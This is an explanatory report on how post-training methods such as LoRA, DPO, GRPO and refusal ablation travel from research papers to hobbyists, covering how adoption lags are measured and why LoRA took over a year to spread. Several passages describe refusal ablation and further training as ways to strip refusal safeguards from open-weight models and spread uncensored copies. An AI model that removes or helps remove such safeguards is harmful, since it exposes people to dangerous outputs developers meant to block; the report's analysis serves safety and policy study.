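# How fast post-training methods travel from research paper to hobbyist practice

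## What are post-training methods, and how do hobbyists come to use them?

Post-training is everything people do to a language model after its main training on large amounts of text. It turns a program that continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Researchers usually announce a new post-training method in a blog post or a preprint, which is a paper posted online before journal review. Some of these methods reach hobbyists, who apply them to models on their own computers and publish the results. This has happened with four methods. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small add-on to a model and leaves the original unchanged. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) scores each answer against other answers to the same question. Refusal ablation, which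 hobbyists call "abliteration", edits a model so that it mostly stops refusing requests.

All four work on a model's weights. A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. The program assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In main training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned a great deal but is still awkward to use. Asked for the capital of Peru, it may continue with four more quiz questions, because that is often what follows such a question on the web.

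Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest remedy. The developer collects requests paired with good replies and continues training the model on them. This works as long as someone can write the good replies. It is often easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and in those cases developers use preference learning, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers. For years the usual method relied on an algorithm called PPO. The developer first trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers would be preferred. The language model then wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the training program adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) describes how DPO made the reward model unnecessary, and how GRPO and related methods then brought scoring back for tasks such as mathematics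 and code, where a checking program can often supply the score.

Post-training also accounts for a growing share of improvements in models' abilities, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, a heise online article on a yearly review by an international panel of scientists.

Developers use the same tools to train models to refuse dangerous requests. They add examples of polite refusals, and pairs that rank the refusal above the helpful answer. The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as the model's grammar and factual knowledge, and anyone who can adjust those weights can change it.

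### Open weights

Who can adjust a model depends on how its developer releases it. The Combating Terrorism Center explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that users reach a closed model only through the developer's interface, and the developer can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it and for what. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can run, change and share, and the developer cannot recall it.

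Releasing a model's weights falls short of what programmers mean by open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. That omission hardly matters to somebody who wants to change how a model behaves, because the weights are enough.

When a model's weights are released for download, some of its safeguards stay with the developer. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers layering safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards, so that one layer catches what another misses. Only the training layer is part of the downloaded file. A filter on the company's servers isn't included, and if the developer supplies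 one separately, the user can leave it off. The company also can't monitor a model running on someone's own computer. That leaves only refusal training, which the user can change by training the model further.

The Centre for Future Generations argues in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that doing so takes little expertise or money. That is a fair description for someone who already has a working method and good tools, but it was much less true for whoever had to invent the method.

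The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Hugging Face报告* (2026), reported an estimate that leading open models match the best closed models' scores on some tests two to five months later.

### The hobbyists and the Hub

Hobbyists in this report are individuals and small groups without a laboratory's backing. They use a gaming graphics card at home or rent a bigger one by the hour, and they swap advice on forums. In *The state of open source AI models in 2025*, Clyburn (2026) lists hobbyists who run models on their own hardware among those who need downloadable models, along with organisations that must keep their systems on their own premises.

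Memory is usually the main obstacle for hobbyists, who usually get around it with quantization, a form of compression that stores each weight less precisely, for instance in four bits instead of sixteen. This shrinks a model with 27 billion weights from about 54 gigabytes to about 14, small enough for one good consumer graphics card, with some loss of accuracy.

There is no census of hobbyists. The closest substitute is a study of downloads, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), which uses Hugging Face's complete records from June 2020 to August 2025 and covers 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Up to 2022, models uploaded by companies accounted for about 69% of downloads and those uploaded by unaffiliated users for about 17%. In 2025 the shares were 37% and 39%. "Unaffiliated" only roughly means "hobbyist", since many professionals upload models under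 their own names. The figures also include image and speech models, and models that generate text made up only about a fifth of the 2025 downloads. Still, a shift of that size is hard to explain without a lot of amateurs.

The same records give some indication of hobbyists' hardware. Models downloaded in 2025 had a mean of 20.8 billion weights but a median of only 406 million. Some downloads of small models come from automated systems, but Longpre and colleagues still interpret the gap as a divide between a few power users with high-end hardware and a majority whose computers have improved much more slowly. They also describe intermediary accounts that compress, convert or adapt other people's models rather than training their own from scratch. Three of these accounts received over 22% of the downloads of models less than a year old.

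Most of this sharing takes place on the Hub, Hugging Face's website, where people publish models and modified versions of them. Hugging Face (2026), in its Spring report on open source, put the Hub at 13 million users, more than 2 million public models and over 500,000 datasets by the end of 2025. By late October 2026, the company's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models. 凤凰网, reporting on the company's Fall survey, put the number of new repositories (project folders that hold a model, a dataset or a small application) at about 2 million for the first ten months of the year. The chipmaker Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, reported more than 18 million users and promised that the Hub would stay open to models from every maker. The purchase is expected to be completed in the first half of 2027,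 according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026).

By the end of July 2026, 85.6% of models on the Hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of models accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, according to Hugging Face's summer survey, as reported in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). So a model's presence on the Hub is good evidence that somebody managed to apply a method, but not that anybody else wanted the result.

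### Five steps from paper to upload

Suppose a research group finds a new way to train a model to give shorter answers without leaving out anything important.

The group posts a preprint. This is the method's first disclosure, meaning its earliest public description. Other people no longer have to find out whether the idea can work or try the dozen variants that failed, but all they have so far is some equations and a table of results. To use the method, they must write the training program themselves and guess at whatever the paper left out, which few hobbyists can do.

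Some weeks later the group publishes its code. Others no longer have to implement the method from the equations, and they can check the code where the paper is vague. Research code tends to be fragile, though. It may run only on the model the group studied and require eight data-centre GPUs of a kind hobbyists don't own. When it breaks a year later, its writers have moved on to other projects.

Next a programmer adds the method to a library, a collection of code that somebody maintains for others to build on. The two that matter most are from Hugging Face. PEFT, short for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, gathers methods that train as few weights as possible, which saves memory and often computing time. Hugging Face's *Parameter efficient fine-tuning methods*, part of the library's manual, warns that the results may fall short of full training and lists LoRA as the most common way of adding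 small trainable pieces to a model. TRL, short for Transformers Reinforcement Learning, contains training methods such as supervised fine-tuning, reward models, DPO and GRPO. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 75 methods in TRL and 3 million downloads a month, but the downloads include automatic installations, so they are a poor measure of how many people use it.

People who use a library don't have to do the engineering themselves. The brevity method now works with many of the models on the Hub, can be combined with the memory-saving techniques in PEFT, and is maintained by other people. A teaching page from VIPS shows a complete supervised fine-tuning run with TRL in a few lines of code, which load the data, name the model, and start training. Switching to another method in TRL requires different data and changes to a few lines.

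Two further tools, Axolotl and Unsloth, remove some of the remaining work. Axolotl users describe a training run in a configuration file instead of writing a program. Unsloth speeds up training on a single graphics card, which is what most hobbyists have. Both build so closely on TRL that, as Hugging Face acknowledges, a breaking change in TRL used to break them immediately. Once a method is in TRL, adding it to Axolotl and Unsloth usually takes little further work.

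Then someone writes a tutorial. Even with only a few lines of code to write, a beginner has to work out which model to start from, what the data should look like, how fast to train, whether their graphics card has enough memory, and how to tell a healthy run from a failing one. In a good tutorial, the writer has made those choices and shown that they work. Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation lists an article from March 2023 on training a model of 20 billion weights from human feedback on a consumer card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Owners of such a card could tell from the title that theirs was enough.

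Finally, a reader who had no part in inventing the method follows the tutorial, trains a model and publishes it on the Hub. An upload, meaning a modified model published by someone who didn't invent the method, lets the next user skip the training. Another account often soon adds a copy compressed or converted for ordinary computers, which people can download and use without a large graphics card.

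These chains of reuse can grow long. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the ancestry of 1.86 million models on the Hub. One IBM model had eighteen direct descendants, thirteen compressed and five fine-tuned. Two of the fine-tuned models had descendants of their own, and the whole family came to 147 models over five generations. About 30% of derivative models have a description that includes "automatically generated" or a similar phrase. These phrases appear on fine-tuned models and add-ons but not on merged or compressed models. Laufer and colleagues suspect that the training software writes these descriptions, which would mean that many uploaders wrote nothing about their models themselves. The most popular families grow quickly. Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, gains 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, according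 to Hugging Face's summer survey as quoted by Constellation Research.

Real methods follow these steps less neatly than the imaginary one. Authors may publish the paper and code on the same day, or write the tutorial themselves, and a hobbyist may upload a model trained with the method long before any library supports it. The adoption lag for each later step is the time from first disclosure to that step. A method can have a short lag to library support but a long lag to the first upload worth using.

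Methods for removing refusals and methods for making refusals harder to remove can both spread from papers into practice, but different people need to adopt them. Once one hobbyist uploads an uncensored model, an open-weight model deliberately modified to refuse less, others can download it without applying the removal method themselves. A protective method has to reach the developer before the model is released, because nobody can add protection to copies that other people have already downloaded. According to Hugging Face's Spring report, active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average and peaks almost immediately after release. If protective methods take a year to reach developers and removal methods take a month to reach hobbyists, most models will spend their popular weeks with safeguards that anyone can avoid by downloading a different version. We can test whether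 the speeds really differ this much by comparing the dates when methods of each kind were published and adopted.

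## How can the time from paper to practice be measured?

An adoption lag is the time between the date a method became public and the date people adopted it. Each step from paper to practice has its own lag, so no single number can represent the lag of LoRA or DPO.

The time from paper to practice can be measured as four lags, all counted from first disclosure. The library lag ends when a maintained library first includes the method. The tutorial lag ends when someone publishes instructions a beginner could follow. The upload lag ends with the first outside upload. The lag to widespread use ends at a threshold, such as the hundredth upload from different accounts. Any threshold is arbitrary, so researchers should choose it before they look at the data. Otherwise, they could pick one that makes almost any method look fast or slow.

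Even the library lag depends on the library chosen. Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, traced the code history of TRL and six other free libraries for reinforcement learning with language models. For recent methods that were added, the median wait was 25 days at verl, 35 days at TRL and 167 days at Nvidia's NeMo-RL. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, reached TRL three days after its preprint and four more libraries within the week. Lags can also differ between methods from the same paper. The DAPO paper of March 2025 proposed several changes to reinforcement learning. One was in a library the next day, three arrived after 17 days, and another took 73 days.

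### The records behind the dates

The date of first disclosure usually comes from the submission history on arXiv, which hosts most machine-learning preprints and records the exact day of each version. However, the first version of a preprint isn't always the first public description of a method. Truncated importance sampling, which six of Pan's seven libraries now include, comes from a blog post that Pan could date only to August 2025. For 5 of 42 source papers, Pan found the method in a library before the preprint was out, and REINFORCE++ was there 55 days early. A negative lag like this usually means that the disclosure was dated too late.

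Other methods are easy to overlook because they first appear deep inside a report on a new model. Pan read 40 model reports whose titles and abstracts gave no sign of a new training method, and 6 described a reusable one in the body.

Release notes give a date for the library step, but it can be late because programmers first add a method to the main branch, the current working copy of the code, and only later include it in a numbered release. Pan dates methods by the main branch, so hobbyists who install only numbered releases wait somewhat longer than those figures suggest. Version labels in the source code are even less reliable. *Bridging the Language Gap* (2022), a study of machine-learning libraries, found that 58 of 134 had published an installable package before the first version label appeared in their source code.

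Some companies also publish months of work at once, which hides the day each part was ready. Pan can therefore say only that the method CISPO reached a library within 135 days. Methods are also hard to track because libraries often use different names for the same one. Pan's software first matched these names to a catalogue, then searched the code for references to papers. The search found nine general-purpose methods that the matching had missed.

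Tutorials have the poorest records of when they were first published. Writers revise their pages, and the date at the top may be that of the latest revision. The earliest copy in a web archive shows only that the page existed by then.

The Hub's creation dates are an imperfect record of when a method was first used in an uploaded model. The Hub began recording them on 2 March 2022, and Laufer and colleagues found that every older model carries that same date. Any LoRA models uploaded between the method's release in 2021 and March 2022 therefore can't be dated this way. The date also records when the project folder was created, and the owner may add the model later. Models that users have deleted no longer appear in the listing, so if the first upload made with a method is gone, the second is counted as the first and the measured lag is too long.

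Most of these errors probably amount to days or weeks. They hardly matter for a method that took a year to spread, but they can easily exceed the lag of one that took a week.

### Methods that never spread

People write histories of successful methods, which is a worse problem than inexact dates. This report covers LoRA, DPO, GRPO and refusal ablation because they spread, so we can't tell from them how long a typical method takes to reach hobbyists.

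Pan's study is valuable because it starts from the papers, and so includes methods that no library has adopted. Pan screened 6,939 papers from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 1,598 that proposed a general method, meaning one intended for language models at large rather than a single task. Only 37 of these, or 2.3%, reached any of the seven libraries. Among recent methods that were added, the median wait was 30 days. That median leaves out the methods that haven't been added, so on its own it makes libraries seem to take up new research much faster than they do.

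The failures are also hard to find afterwards. For 1,500 of the 1,561 general methods that no library included, no thread in the libraries' public discussions links to the paper or gives its title. A researcher who started with the libraries and worked backwards would miss those papers.

Some methods that libraries have not yet included may still be added. By October 2026, libraries had included 31 of the 769 general methods from 2025 and only 6 of the 829 from the first half of 2026, but the newer methods had had less time. Statisticians call methods that have not yet been adopted censored cases. If such a method is ten months old, its lag is known only to be more than ten months. Leaving out censored cases, or treating them as adopted on the day the study ended, makes adoption look faster than it is.

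An invented example shows the size of the error. Hobbyists adopt four of six published methods, after 2, 5, 12 and 20 months. The other two are still unadopted when the study ends, 24 and 30 months after their publication. The median time to adoption for the four adopted methods is 8.5 months.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical research on survival times, uses all six. At each adoption date, the fraction of waiting methods that remained unadopted is 1 − d/n, where n methods were waiting just before that date and d of them were adopted on it. The estimate, S(t), is the product of these fractions over every adoption date up to t.

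| Month | Methods waiting just before | Adopted that month | Fraction still waiting afterwards | Estimated share unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 83% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 67% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 50% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 33% |

The median is the first month in which the share still unadopted has fallen to half, which is month 12. The two unadopted methods have no row of their own, but they are among those waiting in every row, and that is what moves the median from 8.5 to 12. (The share stays at exactly 50% until month 20, so some statistical programs would report the midpoint, 16. Six methods are very few.)

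Here simple counting would give the same percentages, because both unadopted methods were observed for longer than the slowest adoption took. The multiplication becomes useful when some methods are recent. Suppose the method observed for 24 months had instead come out only 8 months before the study ended. It would count among the methods still waiting at months 2 and 5, then leave the calculation. Three methods would remain at month 12, and one of them would be adopted then, so the share unadopted would be 67% × 2/3, or 44%. The estimate would use the recent method's eight months of waiting without assuming whether it was adopted later.

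It does assume that methods whose observation ends early have the same prospects as those observed for longer, which is doubtful for post-training. Pan grouped the papers by quarter and counted how many general methods a library had included within 180 days. Over five quarters, the quarterly number of papers grew from 72 to 386 while the number included stayed between 5 and 7, so the share fell from 6.9% to 1.3%. A method published in 2026 faces far more competition than one from early 2025, and pooling methods from both periods would make the newer ones' chances look better than they are.

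A fixed window like Pan's avoids some of this trouble but ignores anything that happens later. Over all five quarters, libraries added 30 of 1,155 methods within 180 days. A Kaplan-Meier curve for all 1,155 methods would still be above 97% at that point, far from the 50% needed to report a median lag.

### What the Hub's data can show

Pan's study follows methods only as far as the libraries, so it can't show whether anybody then used them. There appears to be no comparable study of the lags to a first tutorial or a first outside upload. Anyone measuring those lags has to use the Hub's own data, which Hugging Face didn't design for that purpose.

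The first difficulty is telling what a model was made from. Uploaders can add a tag that names the parent model, but they can leave it out or name the wrong one. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, used these tags to count the descendants of about 1,500 leading language models. They excluded repackaged copies and descendants with five or fewer downloads, but spam still distorted their June 2024 figures.

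Many models also lack descriptions. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that in October 2022 only 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the Hub had a model card, the page where an uploader describes the model. Those models drew 90.5% of all downloads. By 2025, Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67% of models. Popular models therefore tend to be documented, but the first upload made with a new method may well come from an unknown account that wrote no description.

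The training method somebody used is even harder to identify. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators to record such details for 2,875 of the most downloaded models, because the Hub's own data often lacked them. Doing this by hand for two million models isn't feasible. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace*, identified fine-tuned models by their tags and names, and accepted that they would miss some. Names can mislead because a model trained with DPO may not have "DPO" in its name, and a model that does may have inherited it from its parent model. Counts of uncensored models depend on the same kind of guesswork.

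Downloads are a natural measure of widespread use, but Lambert and Brand explain that the Hub counts requests for a model's files rather than people, and that these include requests from bots and automatic tests. A company that downloads a model once and copies it to a thousand machines adds one to the total. Old models also collect downloads long after people have lost interest in them. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small model called OPT-125M for its automatic tests, and hardly anyone uses that model for anything else.

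Longpre and colleagues dealt with this by counting at most one download per user per day and, for many of their results, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. They also dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which removed more than half of the models on the Hub but only 2.4% of the downloads. That cutoff suits a study of popularity, but it could exclude the very model needed to date a first upload, which may have had only twelve downloads.

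For years there was no public download history either. The Hub shows only current totals, so Bhandari and colleagues began recording them daily in September 2024. Lambert and Brand got older monthly figures for six large developers from Hugging Face and started their own daily record in July 2025. Longpre and colleagues then released the weekly figures behind their study. These figures cover the early spread of all four methods in this report but not the past year.

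A model's first few weeks of downloads are a poor predictor of its later downloads. Bhandari and colleagues used a curve that describes how scientific papers collect citations. Its three parameters are how soon interest peaks, how slowly it fades, and how attractive the item is compared with its rivals. The curve fitted the number of fine-tuned versions of most models reasonably well. But when applied to the first 20 days of downloads of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, it predicted 1.3 billion downloads within 75 days. By March 2026, more than a year after R1's release, all the Chinese models that Lambert and Brand tracked had 1.15 billion downloads combined.

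Even with perfect records, upload lags from different years would not be quite comparable, because the number of hobbyists keeps growing. In 2022 the number of models on the Hub was doubling every 22 weeks. The upload lag measures only how quickly the fastest hobbyist acts. If each hobbyist independently had the same small chance of trying a new method on any given day, then with ten times as many hobbyists the first upload would come about ten times sooner on average, even though no individual had become quicker. The true effect is surely smaller, because real hobbyists copy one another and wait for the same tools. Still, growth in the number of hobbyists must account for part of any difference between the upload lag of LoRA in 2021 and that of refusal ablation in 2024.

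### Papers that come with code

Several older studies looked at the release of research code, the step between preprint and library. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, examined papers from three large conferences in machine learning, robotics and control. At NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, the share of papers with public code rose from 27.6% in 2016 to more than 60% from 2019 onward. By 2021 it had reached only about 5% at the robotics conference and 2.6% at the control conference. They gathered the links by automatic search in August 2022, so their figures show whether code was available by then, but not how long after the paper it was released.

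Links from papers to code are unreliable. In *GitHub Repositories with Links to Academic Papers*, Wattanakriengkrai, Chinthanet and colleagues (2020) searched 4.8 million projects created on the code-sharing site GitHub between 2014 and 2018, and found 20,278 whose front page appeared to cite a paper. They checked a sample of 377 and confirmed that 344 did. More than half of the cited papers contained no link back to any project. Anyone who relies on links in papers will therefore miss many implementations, especially those by outsiders, which may not have existed when the paper came out.

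A code release is a poor measure of adoption, because published code often goes unused. In *How do Software Engineering Researchers Use GitHub?*, Alrashedy and Binjahlan (2023) started from about 10,000 software engineering papers and examined 309 projects that the papers' authors had published. About a third attracted virtually no recognition, and two thirds drew no questions or contributions. In a sample of papers from 2025, Pan found that 44% had released training code, both among papers whose methods reached a library and among those whose methods did not.

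### Seventeen years or thirty days?

Other fields have measured such lags for decades and have repeatedly found a figure of 17 years. *Software Technology Maturation* (Redwine and Riddle, 1985) traced how software technologies developed. According to Pfleeger (1998), it found that a technology took 17 years on average, with a range of 11 to 23, to go from the first formulation of the idea to the point where anyone could consider popularising it. Pfleeger's list of the technologies studied includes Unix, structured programming and Smalltalk-80, which are not a random sample of the ideas programmers had in those years.

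In medicine, people often say that research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that three sources had arrived at 17 years even though they measured different parts of the process. One of the three had added up averages from separate studies of different stages. For one stage, it had used a single figure in place of an estimate of 6 to 13 years. With the full range, its total would have been 17 to 23 years.

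Adding up the typical lags for each stage can give the wrong total, even within a single study. In a study of AIDS trials by Ioannidis (1998), which Morris and colleagues include in their table, the median time was 2.6 years from registration to the end of the trial, 1.4 years from the end of the trial to submission, and 0.8 years from submission to publication. These medians add up to 4.8 years, but the median time from registration to publication was 5.5 years. For the same reason, adding a typical library lag to a typical delay between library and upload would not give a reliable upload lag.

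The medical studies also differ in whether they work backward or forward in time. One team started with publications cited more than 1,000 times and traced each treatment back to its first description, a median of 24 years earlier. Stern and Simes (1997) started with studies submitted to an Australian hospital's ethics committee and followed them forward, including the unsuccessful ones. Studies with positive results took between 3.9 and 5.7 years to be published. The range for studies with negative or inconclusive results was 6.9 years to infinity, because some had never been published.

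In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) tried to make such measurements more rigorous. They cut a list of nearly 200 possible milestones to 11, each of which had to have a clear date, matter to the length of the process, and be findable in generally available records. They then tested the list on seven case studies in heart disease and mental health. The separate lags defined above follow the same principle.

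The time from a medical paper's publication to its use in a clinical guideline is a closer comparison for Pan's 30 days than the 17-year figure for medicine, because practitioners look to both guidelines and libraries for methods that somebody else has selected. For UK guidelines, Grant and colleagues (2000) found a median of 8 years and a range from zero to 49. Thirty days is still much shorter, but guideline committees and code reviewers check different things. A guideline committee needs evidence that a treatment helps patients. In the discussions of 88 accepted code contributions that Pan read, reviewers had raised concerns about design in 50 and about missing tests or documentation in 39, and had questioned the evidence for the method in 18.

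## Why did LoRA take more than a year to reach hobbyists?

The LoRA paper appeared in June 2021 with working code. The best-documented early amateur projects date from December 2022 to March 2023, about a year and a half later. The delay is strange because LoRA's main attraction is that it reduces the memory needed for training, and memory is usually what hobbyists lack most.

### How LoRA works

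Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies that list by one matrix after another. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in each matrix W, so training turns W into W + ΔW, where ΔW is a matrix of the same size.

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the guess that this change is much simpler than its size suggests, in the sense that it has a low rank. For example, the 3 by 3 matrix with rows (4, 0, 1), (8, 0, 2) and (12, 0, 3) has rank one because every row is a multiple of the first. Multiplying the column (1, 2, 3) by the row (4, 0, 1) gives all nine numbers. Adding up r such products gives a matrix of rank at most r.

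LoRA leaves W frozen and writes the change as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The model then computes

h = Wx + (α/r)BAx

where h is the output and α is a constant that sets the strength of the add-on. Training adjusts only B and A. At the start A contains random numbers and B contains zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as it did before.

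A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. With r = 8, A and B each have 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights, so training adjusts 65,536 weights, or 0.39% of the original count. Doubling r doubles that share. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank as low as one or two could be enough.

After training, the user can multiply B by A, scale the result and add it to W. This is called merging, and it produces an ordinary model of the original size and speed. Earlier add-on methods inserted extra layers, which the computer had to work through one after another. In Hu and colleagues' test on a medium-sized GPT-2, those layers made single short requests 21% to 30% slower. The user can also undo a merge by subtracting the scaled product, then add a different adapter (the trained pair of matrices).

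### What it saves

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. For every weight it adjusts, the usual training program also stores a gradient, which records how the weight should change, and running averages of past gradients. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of graphics memory per billion weights, or 16 bytes per weight. By that rule, full fine-tuning of the example matrix takes 268 MB. With LoRA, the frozen matrix takes two bytes per weight, about 34 MB, and the adapter adds 1 MB.

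Real savings are usually smaller, partly because training also has to store intermediate results. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced memory use from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. Almost all of the remaining memory held the frozen model, which LoRA does not shrink.

The saving in file size is much larger, because the user needs to store only B and A. With r = 4 and adapters on two kinds of matrix, the file for a customised version of GPT-3 shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB. A hundred such versions would take 354 GB, including one copy of the original model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

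Small files matter a great deal to people who publish models from home. PyPI's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)*, an early project page for the PEFT library, gives the example of a model with 3 billion weights, whose full file is 11 GB and whose adapter is 19 MB. At a home upload speed of 20 megabits per second, the full file takes about 73 minutes and the adapter takes 8 seconds. Someone who already has the base model can collect dozens of adapters and switch between them, whether they add a drawing style, add a language or make the model refuse less often. But an adapter is useless without the base model it was trained for, so many uploaders also publish merged models, which are easier to use but as large as the original.

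### From June 2021 to March 2023

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the creation dates of the code projects. A programmer can create a project privately and make it public later, so these are the earliest dates on which anyone else could have seen the code.

| Date | Step | Time since the preprint | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Preprint | none | Hu and colleagues |
| 18 June 2021 | Authors' code project | under a month | Ecosyste.ms |
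| 25 November 2022 | PEFT project created | 17 months | Ecosyste.ms |
| 8 December 2022 | Simo Ryu's LoRA project for Stable Diffusion | almost 18 months | Ecosyste.ms |
| 10 February 2023 | Hugging Face announces PEFT | almost 20 months | Hugging Face |
| 13 March 2023 | Alpaca-LoRA project | almost 21 months | Ecosyste.ms |

The library lag is thus between 17 and 20 months. Twenty months is probably closer to what users experienced, since a copy of the inventors' project page on GitHub (*LoRA*) also dates PEFT's support for the method to February 2023.

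Image-makers adopted LoRA before the library did. The weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text, had been public since August 2022. Synced's *Hugging Face Releases LoRA Scripts for Efficient Stable Diffusion Fine Tuning* (2023) credits independent researchers such as Simo Ryu with the idea of applying LoRA to it. Users could already teach Stable Diffusion a face or a style with a method called DreamBooth, but according to Replicate's *Introducing LoRA*, that took about twenty minutes and produced a file of several gigabytes. Ryu's version took as little as eight minutes and produced a file of about 5 MB. A copy of Ryu's project page, GitHub's *Using LoRA to fine tune on illustration dataset*, advertises the small files as easy to share and download.

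LoRA's lower memory use must have helped too. In Hugging Face's tests for the early PEFT page, full fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion took 27.5 GB of memory, slightly more than the best gaming cards had. LoRA took 15.5 GB, or 8.1 GB if the program recomputed some intermediate results instead of storing them.

Amateurs began fine-tuning language models in March 2023. In late February, Meta had released LLaMA to researchers, a family of models with 7 to 65 billion weights, and copies soon circulated more widely. Stanford researchers then trained the smallest model to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in a blog post of 13 March, *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, that the Stanford team had needed only 52,000 examples and about $100.

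A programmer with the username tloen started Alpaca-LoRA the same day. Hack Liberty's copy of *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) records an initial version on the afternoon of 13 March and one labelled "Ready to go" 24 hours later. The project reproduced Alpaca with LoRA and put the adapter on the Hub. Its instructions, in the same copy, describe using PEFT to train in under five hours on one RTX 4090, a gaming card. By comparison, the company Replicate's instructions for recreating Alpaca, which Willison (2023) linked to in *16th March 2023*, used one or more A100s, data-centre processors that most people would have to rent. By January 2024 about 17,800 GitHub users had bookmarked Alpaca-LoRA and some 2,200 had copied its code.

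Alpaca-LoRA is one of the earliest amateur adapters for a language model with a firm date and a large following, but it may not have been the first. Somebody could have trained one in 2021 and told hardly anyone, and the Hub's creation dates don't go back far enough to show whether anyone did.

### What were hobbyists missing?

One explanation for the delay is that LoRA was never hard to understand, but hobbyists lacked good open models and cheap hardware. The dates support most of this explanation, though the claim about hardware needs revising.

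Lack of understanding seems a poor explanation for the delay. The code came out in the same month as the preprint, though at first only for GPT-2. A second version of the paper, in October 2021, added finished examples for two more families of smaller models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and its results were clear. On a standard set of language tests, RoBERTa-large averaged 88.9 after full fine-tuning of its 355 million weights and 89.0 after LoRA training of 0.8 million. Hu and colleagues also wrote that the principle applies to matrices of this type in any deep-learning model, which includes Stable Diffusion. People picked up LoRA quickly once they had a model they wanted to change. Ryu's project began less than four months after Stable Diffusion's release, and Alpaca-LoRA took a day.

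Users did not yet know where best to put the adapters. Hu and colleagues had put them only on matrices in the model's attention layers, the parts that relate each token to earlier ones. Others copied that choice, which later turned out to be a poor default for larger models. The amateurs of March 2023 went ahead without knowing this, so it may have made their models somewhat worse but can't have delayed them.

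Hardware is a less clear explanation, because the best card a hobbyist could reasonably buy gained no memory between LoRA and Alpaca-LoRA. Nvidia had sold a gaming card with 24 GB, the RTX 3090, since September 2020, nine months before LoRA. The RTX 4090 that trained Alpaca-LoRA also has 24 GB.

The software for fitting models onto those cards improved. LoRA alone was often not enough. In the tests on the early PEFT page, full fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights ran out of memory even on an 80 GB data-centre card. LoRA reduced the memory needed to 32 GB, still too much for a 24 GB card, and also moving part of the work to the computer's ordinary memory reduced it to 18 GB. In August 2022, Hugging Face's *A Gentle Introduction to 8-bit Matrix Multiplication for transformers at scale* (2022) announced that users of the company's main library could save memory by loading models with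 eight bits per weight instead of sixteen. Hobbyists in 2021 had much the same cards but fewer of these ways to save memory.

The remaining explanation is the models available at the time. Hu and colleagues' most striking savings were on GPT-3, whose weights OpenAI never released, and which would have needed 350 GB of memory even with LoRA. RoBERTa-large was much smaller. By the 16 GB rule, full fine-tuning takes less than 6 GB, so a hobbyist with a decent card could retrain the whole model and had little reason to learn a new method. The largest open models were too expensive for hobbyists to fine-tune. Hugging Face estimated in August 2022 that fine-tuning BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, would take 72 A100s at about $15,000 each, or roughly $1.1 million in hardware.

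LoRA is most useful for models between those extremes, with perhaps 3 to 30 billion weights. A lack of such models can't fully explain the delay, because GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, came out in June 2021, the same month as LoRA. The early PEFT page lists it as a supported model, along with GPT-Neo, OPT and BLOOM. Hobbyists could have trained adapters for GPT-J a year and a half before Alpaca-LoRA, and perhaps a few did. But GPT-J had no counterpart to Alpaca, a cheap demonstration that a small model could become a passable chatbot. Willison put LLaMA in the same class as GPT-3 and was excited that people could now run such a model on their own computers. An open model probably had to be good enough for ordinary people to want their own version of it, and for text that happened only in early 2023.

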